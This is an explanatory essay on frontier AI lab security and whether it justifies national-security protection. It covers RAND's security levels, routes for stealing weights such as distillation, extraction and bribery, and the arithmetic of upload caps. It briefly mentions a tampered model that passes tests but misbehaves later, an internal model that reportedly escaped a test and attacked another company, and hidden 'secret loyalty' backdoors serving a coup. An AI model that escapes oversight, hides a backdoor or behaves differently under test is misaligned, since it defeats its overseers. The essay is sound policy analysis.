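# Do security failures at AI labs justify protecting AI as a national-security asset?

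## What AI labs have to protect, and how protection is graded

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. They are built by a handful of companies, known in the field as labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some observers hold that frontier AI is now so valuable, and so dangerous in the wrong hands, that governments must see it strictly protected from thieves and hostile states, and that the labs' own security falls short. Others worry more about the effects of that protection. Once officials treat a matter as a security threat, they can claim exceptional powers and secrecy over it, a process known as securitisation. These critics expect securitisation to concentrate control, so that ever fewer people decide how AI is built, who may use it and who may inspect it.

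An AI lab holds at least four things worth stealing, though people on both sides of the debate tend to talk about "stealing AI" as if there were only one. These assets differ a good deal in how a thief would copy them and how long the copy would stay useful.

### What a thief could take

The most obvious target is the model itself. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The lab's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) then offer little protection, because a thief can leave out the filters and retrain the model to drop its refusals.

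*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the source of most of the vocabulary used in later discussion. It focused on weights because they condense everything that makes a model expensive, namely the data, the methods and the months of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

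Model weights can be copied exactly, like any other file, without affecting the original, and a copy can't be recalled. By mid-2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking permanently, citing reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A stolen copy would stay near the frontier for a limited time, probably no more than two years, because the thief doesn't get the model's successors. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy.

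Algorithmic insights are the know-how for building models, including methods, code and experimental results. They are held in documents, chat logs and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, describes the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. It estimates that insights stay useful for weeks to years, depending on how soon a better method appears and how soon someone else has the same idea. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. It is of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to train a frontier model, although such a thief could still sell it.

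Labs also have to protect access to their models. They restrict some models to their own staff or approved customers, but an attacker with a stolen login can query such a model without having its weights. The attacker loses access once the lab notices and closes the account, but keeps the answers and can use them for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model, along with "model extraction", in which the attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's replies.

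The newest item that labs have to protect is unpublished discoveries made with their models, which the first RAND report does not cover. ABC News (2026), in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected*, reports that on 5 December 2026 the two companies announced that unreleased models of theirs had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems on which online encryption relies. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. A finding like this might fit in a short document or be memorized, and it stays useful for as long as the vulnerable systems remain in service, which could be years. According to the same news report, the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, while American and British authorities aim for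 a general upgrade by the start of 2031. Even after an upgrade, an attacker who had stored old encrypted traffic might still be able to read it.

### Who might try, and how

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" by what they can bring to a single operation, from an amateur with a thousand dollars to a state programme with a billion. Lone hackers fill the bottom two classes. The middle class covers criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies, and would normally include a competitor willing to break the law. States occupy the top two classes, which differ in how much priority a state gives the operation. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred fourth-class operations a year, but fifth-class operations are for the handful of targets that a government wants most.

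Insiders are hard to place on this ladder. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who steals, leaks or tampers. A disgruntled researcher may have no money or hacking skill, yet already have access that ten professionals would spend months trying to gain. RAND puts insiders in the middle class with the syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the defences overlap only in part. A state can also recruit an insider, in which case the lab faces both threats at once.

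For the methods, RAND compiled 38 "attack vectors" in nine classes. Four of the classes are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going round it (by finding a forgotten second copy of the weights, say). The other five are

- attacks peculiar to AI, distillation and extraction among them;
- listening in on networks and equipment, or reaching machines that have no network connection;
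- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in;
- compromise of a supplier;
- working on people, through bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate.

Most of these 38 attack routes have been used in practice, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for states. The number of routes matters because they are independent, so a lab with flawless software can still lose its weights if a technician takes a bribe.

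### The five security levels

Each attacker class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it could probably stop attackers in the matching class from stealing the weights. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed effort behind one operation | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins; a log of who opened the weights |
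| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's own access | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
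| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Weights on isolated machines; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion | Weights on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers of defence |

The "layers" in the last row show how steeply the demands climb. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four, and SL5 eight. RAND defines levels one to four as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. In 2024 it judged that no lab could yet build an SL5 system. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State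 Hackers, FT Reports*, relayed a Financial Times account that placed both companies at or just below SL3, well short of SL5.

RAND's scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and its scores for what each attacker can do reflect the rough middle of their opinions. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic questions at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A rating such as SL3 is therefore useful shorthand for the sort of attacker a lab could probably keep out, but a poor basis for fine comparisons between labs.

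### Why a file can be guarded like an object

Digital secrets such as passwords are usually hard to protect because they are small. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out early on that model weights are very large files, and that an organisation can watch for large amounts of data leaving. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) notes that weights must leave a data centre either physically, on a hard drive, or through the building's internet connection. Guards and searches cover the physical route, and the owner can limit the connection's bandwidth.

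Weights are easier to protect because hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, so a lab can keep a few copies in a few places and let everyone else work through an interface. The weights are also too large to memorise, whereas RAND notes that an engineer could leave with a model's architecture (the structure that the weights fill in) in their head. But unlike the theft of a physical object, copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner may never learn of the theft, so the defence has to work while the copying is going on.

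Some arithmetic shows what narrowing the pipe achieves. Suppose that

- the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), which corresponds to 500 billion numbers stored at 16 bits each;
- the attacker already controls the machines that hold them;
- the line out of the building carries 1 gigabit, or 0.125 GB, per second.

Copying time is file size divided by outgoing rate. At full speed, that is 1,000 GB ÷ 0.125 GB per second = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. If the owner caps everything that leaves the building at 50 GB a day, the same copy takes at least 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 days, even if the attacker uses the entire allowance. The cap has to apply to the total, because an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could otherwise take a ten-thousandth of the file from each and finish before anyone noticed.

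The cap does not catch thieves by itself, but it leaves almost three weeks in which monitoring might. At SL3, RAND expects automatic alerts for jumps in outgoing data volume, unusually long connections and output that does not read like text.

Twenty days is too optimistic, though, because a thief does not need the whole file. Models still perform decently with each number cut to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to 250 GB and the theft to five days. Many models also consist of many sub-networks, or "experts", and a quarter of them might be dangerous enough. That leaves about 62 GB, which would take about thirty hours to steal. RAND therefore advises defenders to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The owner in the example would then have to lower the cap to 5 GB a day to restore the twenty days.

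RAND suggests even stricter limits. At SL4, it proposes that hardware limit outgoing data to around 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB file. Taking out the full file would then need twenty years, and the version a tenth that size would need two, by which time the model would be old. At SL3, it suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a ceiling of perhaps fifty such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take out the smaller file's 100 GB, but fifty hijacked accounts could do it in two months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the quota.

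Upload limits are harder to set for a data centre that serves customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that a frontier lab's data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of legitimate output a day, and that the weights are also 1 to 10 TB, so a day's legitimate traffic is about as large as the weights. If the owner of the 1 TB file had to set the limit at 1 TB a day to serve its users, an attacker using a tenth of that traffic would need ten days to steal the full file and one day to steal the compressed version. Compressing text before it leaves would let the lab send the same answers under a lower limit. Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg and four co-authors, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about them. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging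 to normal work. On the figures above, both groups could be right, the first about a research cluster and the second about a data centre that serves the public.

### Security and secrecy

The measures in that example don't keep any information about the model secret. The lab could publish the model's size, its test results, its failures and the existence of the cap, and copying the model would take just as long. Security in this sense limits who can take the model, while secrecy limits who may know about it. Either can exist without the other. An outside inspector can examine a model through an interface that doesn't allow copying, and a company that tells the public nothing can still leave its weights on a badly configured server.

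A lab can therefore protect its weights well with fairly little secrecy, though at SL4 RAND would have labs classify the sensitive details of their protective systems, since those details could help an attacker. RAND also wanted more openness about security in general. It argued that one security team's idiosyncratic judgement could have consequences far beyond its own company, and that policymakers cannot engage with a lab's plans unless they understand how its measures translate into protection.

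For insights, the distinction nearly disappears, because the thing worth stealing is knowledge and the only way to stop people taking it is to limit who has it. RAND's parallel scale for insights goes from need-to-know sharing at its second level to reviews of what staff publish and rules for their social media at its fourth. These measures keep out spies, but also colleagues, academics and anyone else who might have spotted a mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve such treatment.

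Unpublished discoveries raise the same difficulty more acutely. Anyone who learns enough about a weakness in encryption has the discovery itself, but the people who run the vulnerable systems need to know something about it to repair them. Somebody has to decide whom to tell first and how much to tell them. In the case Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, the two companies made that decision and told the US government before the public.

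## The case for guarding frontier AI as a national-security asset

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose whom to tell about the weaknesses in encryption because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had stolen the findings first. People who regard frontier AI as a national-security asset don't want governments to rely on that kind of luck. Their argument has six premises:

1. Frontier models have military and intelligence value.
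2. A copy gives a thief much of that value for a small part of the cost, and the thief can strip out the safeguards.
3. Capable adversaries want such a copy.
4. The labs' present security would not stop them.
5. Companies spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people.
6. Strong security takes years to build, so the work has to start before the danger is plain.

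Advocates conclude that governments should require stringent protection for frontier AI and help provide it. None of them numbers the steps this way, and they disagree about which steps matter most.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an internal memo criticising security at OpenAI before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) and, beyond it, superintelligence. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that AGI secrets deserve the same protection as American bomber and submarine blueprints, but that the labs guard them the way any start-up guards its software.

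Aschenbrenner did not think the model weights of 2024 were worth much to China. He most feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. A government that stole it could use it to develop its successors, and any American lead would vanish.

He wanted the labs to lock up their know-how before their weights because of how much computing power better methods save. He estimated that they cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Keeping two years of methods secret would then be worth about ten times the computing power, and four years about a hundred times. He roughly estimated that American export controls on chips triple what computing costs a Chinese lab, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel them out. This calculation holds only if Chinese labs don't find equally good methods themselves, and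 some have.

Harris and Harris (2025), who make the same case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, give the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which they say made its training more than ten times as efficient by combining three simple techniques. They run the American firm Gladstone AI, interviewed over a hundred specialists, and take a darker view than Aschenbrenner. They think the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." Chinese agencies are free to spy on American companies and American agencies are not, so a breakthrough in San Francisco may reach China's military before it reaches America's. Their evidence of penetration is mostly the judgement of unnamed former officials and lab staff, and they blacked out long passages, so outsiders can't check much of it.

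The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the main risk lies in models that labs use internally but have not released. A thief could distil such a model into smaller, cheaper ones and so benefit from American research and hardware despite the chip controls. An intruder could also tamper with a model during training so that it passes every test but misbehaves later, perhaps inside a power grid or a weapons programme.

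In December 2026, two former American officials called for stronger security at AI labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, called for isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less staff access to sensitive information. She also wanted the government to give labs classified threat assessments and expert help.

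### What the premises rest on

The first four premises are claims of fact. The least disputed is that frontier AI has military and intelligence value, which even China's intelligence chief seems to accept. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

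There is plenty of evidence that Chinese groups want what the labs have, though much of it concerns methods easier than stealing weights. In September 2026, three American agencies accused China-based companies of distilling American models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A few weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, described a China-aligned group that had impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to try to get the logins of AI policy experts.

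Neither case shows Beijing running the thousand-specialist operation at the top of RAND's scale, and the advocates disagree about how near that is. In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that Chinese leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and he took comfort that American security therefore only had to improve faster than Chinese spying. A year later Harris and Harris doubted that the Party could be much more committed than it already was. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, suggested that the two countries are running different races. He listed weights, algorithms, chips and tacit knowledge of training among the things China may want to steal.

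The premises are also hard to reconcile when advocates state them at full strength. If China has penetrated every lab, and a theft gives it most of a model's value, Chinese models should be about as good as American ones. Yet the Cipher Brief article, written after DeepSeek's success had alarmed Washington, put them seven to ten months behind. Perhaps the spies have taken ideas but not weights, or China lacks the chips to exploit what it has, or it runs stolen models in secret. The first two explanations weaken the case for an emergency, because either the labs are leaking less than Harris and Harris fear or a leak is worth less. The third would strengthen the case, but it is very hard to test from outside.

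As for whether the labs could stop a determined state, Anthropic itself conceded in an August 2026 risk report that they could not.

### Why a company would spend too little

Invented figures make the economic claim about underinvestment easier to follow. Suppose a lab faces a 30 per cent chance of having its best model stolen this year. The theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business. The total cost to society, including the lab, would be $50 billion, because other people would face cyberattacks and a stronger rival army. The lab can buy a basic security package and then add a strong one.

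| | Basic package | Strong package, added to the basic one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lab | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of theft | Falls from 30% to 20% | Falls from 20% to 5% |
| Expected loss the lab avoids | 10% of $2 billion = $200 million | 15% of $2 billion = $300 million |
| Expected loss everyone avoids | 10% of $50 billion = $5 billion | 15% of $50 billion = $7.5 billion |

A lab that considers only its own finances buys the basic package, which costs $100 million and saves it $200 million. It turns down the strong package, which would cost it $1 billion and save it $300 million, although society would gain $7.5 billion from the purchase. Even a careful, well-informed lab would make this choice, because others bear most of the damage, a situation economists call an externality.

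Aschenbrenner's own explanation, which he calls a "tragedy of the commons", is that a lab loses business to its competitors when security slows it down. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone may fall behind, but if every American lab accepts it, they keep their relative positions and the country advances at 90 per cent of full speed with its secrets intact. In the example, suppose that $800 million of the strong package's cost is business lost to labs that didn't slow down. A rule binding every American lab would remove that loss and leave a cost of $200 million, less than the $300 million each lab would save. Every lab would be better off under the rule, though none would adopt the package alone. The rule would not slow Chinese labs, however, and Harris and Harris warn that falling behind through clumsy security is as bad as falling behind through theft.

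Labs do have private reasons to protect themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese industrial espionage, even though they compete fiercely (FDD, 2026, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*). By November, labs were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

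Neuberger, however, pointed to a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on security, as Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders expected at most a light penalty for bad security and stood to lose everything if they fell behind, though he admitted he was guessing. Both accounts fit the premise that labs spend too little on security, but neither shows how large the shortfall is. To measure it, we would need to estimate the damage to outsiders, which depends on what a thief could do with a stolen model.

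### Starting before the danger is plain

The argument about timing is that strong security takes years to build, so work on it must start well before it is needed. Aschenbrenner thought state-proof security would need new hardware, redesigned data centres and several rounds of trial and error. Harris and Harris say security "can't be bolted on later", because chip designs and supply chains take years to change. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about forty people from across the industry, hopes to make it possible within three years, according to one of its leaders in the talk *Security*.

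If a model that is a top-priority target for theft arrives in three years, and the security needed to protect it takes five years to build, the lab must spend two years either running the model without that security or leaving it idle. A government that waits for proof of danger before starting work on the security is in effect accepting one of these outcomes.

Aschenbrenner predicted in mid-2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but a successful theft of ideas may leave no public trace, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say with much confidence whether he was right.

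The uncertainty is a reason to keep options open, and some proposals aim to do so. The task force wants labs to be *able* to adopt SL5, and a plan for a national security sprint from IFP, an American think tank, is likewise meant to give government and industry the option. The research would start now, while the heaviest restrictions on staff and networks could wait for clearer signs of danger. Harris and Harris also argue that investment in chips, power and data centres would have other uses even if superintelligence were decades away, though this is more convincing for a power station than for an isolated network or a vetting department.

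### Three aims that need different protection

Advocates tend to treat three separate reasons for guarding AI as one. A government could accept any one of them and reject the other two, and the system of protection it built would depend on which one it accepted.

Some proponents want above all to keep America ahead of China. War on the Rocks (2025) warned that Beijing could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". Anthropic argued in 2026 that action against chip smuggling and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This goal calls for protecting the newest insights and unreleased models from intelligence services.

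Sabotage matters as much as theft here. One former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a vital part of a large data centre, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. A lab whose secure site is out of action has to stop work or move its weights somewhere less safe. But this aim gives little reason to guard a model that China has already matched, or to keep friendly customers away from a new one. Securing American labs also does nothing about models that China trains itself. In a separate statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army alone.

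Others want to prevent misuse by anyone, including terrorists, criminals and small hostile states. Aschenbrenner also makes this argument, comparing the goal to stopping nuclear proliferation, which America tries to do even though its own arsenal is far larger than any newcomer's. On this argument, the need to guard a model depends on how dangerous it is in absolute terms, and it can stay dangerous long after better models exist.

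*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, recommends the strongest protection for internal models that pose more risk than a company's leading public model. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for safety tests, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Such a model may be far more useful to a criminal than the public one, even if it is no more capable.

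Protection against misuse also has to cover every company with a dangerous model, because a thief will pick the company with the weakest security. A decent standard across twenty companies might do more good than SL5 at two of them. Keeping training insights secret matters less for this purpose, since a criminal gang can't afford to train a frontier model. Monitoring customers matters more, because criminals might buy access to a model instead of stealing it. If someone publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model, guarding the rest does little to prevent misuse.

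The third aim is a lead long enough to give its holder time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, perhaps by pausing for six months of extra research, whereas a lead of one or two months would leave none. The lead provides this time only if its holder is willing to give up part of it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A six-week delay would use up about 12 per cent of a one-year lead, but about 70 per cent of a two-month lead.

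The lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, and Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, so keeping Chinese spies out would not stop OpenAI or Google from overtaking it if it paused. Amodei therefore also proposed that every lab be required to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Strict security could even use up some of the time it is meant to gain, since *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that measures strong enough to keep out state attackers would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. Someone who holds this view should want safety researchers to have good access to the models and a binding promise about how the lead will be used, though wanting to beat China is not in itself a reason for either.

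The aims can conflict. A government that wants an intelligence advantage may prefer to keep a newly found weakness in encryption secret, but preventing misuse requires warning the people who run the vulnerable systems, including some in rival countries.

### From insecure labs to a remedy

Even if all six premises are true, they describe only how things are, so they don't establish what governments should do. At a minimum, advocates have to add that the protection would work, that it would be worth its cost, and that government action would do better than the alternatives. Suppose the strong package in the example above cut the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 19 instead of 5. Society would then spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. Buying the package would be a mistake, even though the lab would be just as insecure without it as in the original example.

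The right remedy also depends on why the labs are insecure, and each explanation suggests something different:

- If labs don't know what foreign intelligence services can do, American agencies can tell them.
- If labs know but leave the damage to others, the government can set a binding standard, make them liable for the harm or subsidise the protection.
- If each lab fears losing ground to its competitors, a common rule may be enough, and the labs might even welcome it.
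- If nobody yet knows how to build SL5, public money can pay for the research.
- If protection requires powers that only a state has, such as deep background checks or prison for leakers, the state has to lend them.

The advocates favor different options. The Cipher Brief article calls for shared intelligence, voluntary guidelines and designating AI as critical infrastructure, with a federal agency to support it. Neuberger wants compulsory measures, while Rosen stresses government help. Harris and Harris describe a national project in partnership with the companies, but most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, did not think the government would run it well from day to day. They would therefore limit the government's role mainly to supervising the project and overseeing security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

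Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing that the state must take charge. He cites a security expert who estimated that, even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made them its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This addresses the right question because it compares remedies instead of describing current security failures. But it is one unnamed person's estimate, and Aschenbrenner's own list of foreign espionage successes includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but replies that nobody else has the experience or the legal powers.

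The government can require that something be protected without owning it. Private companies, for example, run nuclear power stations under government security rules. For a later report on how to govern AI security, RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care businesses. It saw a role for both government and industry, and warned that over-strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. If a rule requires a lab to isolate its model weights, the lab still decides who may use the model, whereas moving the weights to a government facility can give that decision to officials.

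Critics object that the language of national security is part of the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* holds that this language helps create the hostile world it is meant to describe. Harris and Harris share some of the critics' worry about power. They write that if a national project solved both security and control, "a small handful of people" would command the most powerful technology ever made, and that security requirements would keep the group small.

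## The case that security demands concentrate control

Harris and Harris see that small group as a hazard of the project they favour, but critics of securitisation think almost any serious attempt to guard frontier AI would probably produce one, with or without a national project. Few of these critics deny that spies want the models. They argue that each protective measure also gives someone control over a decision that many people used to share, and that whoever gains this control seldom gives it up.

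### Where the idea of securitisation comes from

The term "securitization" comes from international-relations theory. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver compared calling something a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words performs the act. An official who uses the word "security" claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to block the threat. The state and its elites also define how far that right extends, so Wæver thought they could easily use it for their own purposes.

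Wæver and the British theorist Barry Buzan later gave the audience a larger role. Stritzel (2007) quotes their 2003 definition, in which a political community comes to agree that something it values faces an existential threat, and this enables a call for "urgent and exceptional measures". If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of François Hollande, who declared France at war after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ordered a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial domestic powers. Theorists who analyse his speech this way don't doubt that the attacks took place.

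The theory helps distinguish strict protection from exceptional power, though it can't show how likely China is to steal a model. If a legislature debates a security standard for AI labs, publishes it and lets companies challenge it in court, that is ordinary politics, even if the standard is as demanding as SL5. An official who cites an emergency to delay a release on secret grounds for just a week has securitised the matter.

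### Leicht and the AI Now Institute

Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026) accepts most of the case for guarding AI. Leicht expects dangerous capabilities to reach criminals and careless developers unless somebody intervenes, and he thinks no government will tolerate that. But he worries that restrictions could accumulate without anyone planning the overall result. He expects officials to ask the labs whether an outsider could distil a model, jailbreak it or steal it from a poorly run data centre. If the labs answer honestly, they will talk about probabilities and delays, which won't satisfy an intelligence official. The government will then impose a restriction, critics will get it softened but not removed, and the next scare will bring another.

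Leicht also argues that such a lockdown might last, because a government that controls the most advanced AI could use it to watch for rival projects, monitor the use of advanced chips and widen its own lead. He contrasts AI with earlier technologies such as fire, which gave their owners no comparable help in stopping others from getting them.

Leicht was much less sure in 2025 that any of this would happen. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he pointed out that private investors were funding AI progress, that competition between American labs was driving it, and that the governing coalition had little appetite for an expensive takeover. He feared that people who kept calling securitisation inevitable would bring it about. By August 2026 he was writing that "this will happen". He had new evidence, since the government had by then stopped Anthropic from widening access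 to a restricted model and told OpenAI to delay a release, but that evidence covers only a few months under one administration. He also now argues that the labs' dependence on private capital, which he had earlier seen as an obstacle to securitisation, makes them easier to control. His warning about self-fulfilling prophecies applies to his own forecast too, though he softens it by proposing ways to spread authority among agencies, Congress and outside evaluators.

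The AI Now Institute, an American research centre that studies the social effects of AI, is more suspicious of motives. In an article about tech firms that present themselves as fighting for civilisation, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has spoken of "a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding". According to the institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the supposed race with China brings American AI firms government patronage, shields them from regulation and makes them too strategically important to fail. It lists bills that opponents attacked by invoking the arms race, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. OpenAI has argued that a broader copyright exception for training AI is a matter of national security. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes public support for data centres as "a corporate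 takeover of state capacity".

This evidence concerns subsidies and deregulation, whereas a binding security standard restrains the companies. National-security policy doesn't always suit the industry either. AI Now notes that limits on chip exports closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. AI Now's criticism applies better when officials cite the AI race to relax a requirement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this has already happened in military AI, where developers have used talk of an arms race to justify lower safety and security thresholds. If so, appeals to national security can weaken the protection of AI systems.

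A company that resists other rules might nevertheless welcome a costly security rule if it hurt competitors more.

### How protection could narrow control

Much of the cost of strong security is fixed. An isolated network needs guards and engineers whether the lab has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The strong package in the earlier example cost $1 billion, which is 2 per cent of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion but twice the annual revenue of one that takes in $500 million. In his 2025 essay, Leicht suggested that leading developers could use such spending and their ties to government to protect themselves from new competitors.

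Governments can lower the barrier to entry by paying for security research, letting small labs rent secure facilities, and applying the strictest rules only to models above some threshold of danger. The threshold has to depend on the model rather than the size of the company, since thieves look for the weakest lab, so some newcomers would still have to pay the full cost of security. It is hard to say how much this cost would reduce competition, since anyone training a frontier model already has to raise a great deal of money for chips.

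Secrecy damages oversight more directly. Leicht argues that once officials classify the evidence behind a decision, intelligence agencies can say that only they have the knowledge and the secure rooms to make the next one. Outside researchers can't dispute claims about capabilities they aren't allowed to examine. Most legislators, and any court reviewing a blocked release, may have little to go on except the government's account. The loss could be practical as well as constitutional. After an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would feel much worse if an underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency had done it instead.

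But a lab can protect weights without hiding much, as the upload cap showed, and a public standard could require such measures. Where secrecy is harder to avoid, as with a new attack method, a government could classify narrowly and still publish its rules, the number of models it has reviewed and its reasons for blocking any of them. Critics can fairly object that agencies tend to classify more than they need to. That is a reason to limit classification, but not a reason to reject the upload cap, which requires little secrecy.

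Officials can gain power over access to AI models without any new statute. Leicht describes labs that consult officials before a release because they fear something worse, and the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 made that fear concrete. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic-spying service, has also gained a say in which models count as a security matter. An agency that sees a model weeks before the public can delay its release without forbidding it, by taking longer to test it or to reply to the lab. Leicht expects that data-centre operators will eventually have to ask before hosting a model, and multinationals before moving weights abroad, and that neither will be able to predict the answer.

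The usual reply is that labs already hold this power. They offer some models only to customers they choose, so without the state a few unelected executives decide who gets access. Theft also concentrates power, perhaps in worse hands. An autocracy that stole a frontier model could use it for surveillance or war, with no independent court or press to restrain it. Both points are sound, but they support different policies. The danger from an autocracy is a reason to stop theft, but it is no particular reason for officials to choose among a lab's lawful customers, which is the power Leicht fears most.

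### Vetting, insiders and coups

A government that decides who may have a security clearance also decides who may work in the field. That power can discourage dissent. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his Communist associations. A similar system in AI could exclude many foreign researchers and make employees reluctant to contradict officials.

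The best reply comes from people who themselves fear concentrated power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could reshape society, worries that a small group might use AI to carry out a coup. One route is a "secret loyalty", a hidden bias that makes a model serve its developers or some faction. The model might give subtly slanted advice to all its users, or contain a backdoor that only the plotters know how to use. Forethought thinks that if AI made its owner powerful enough, a coup in the United States could become a permanent dictatorship.

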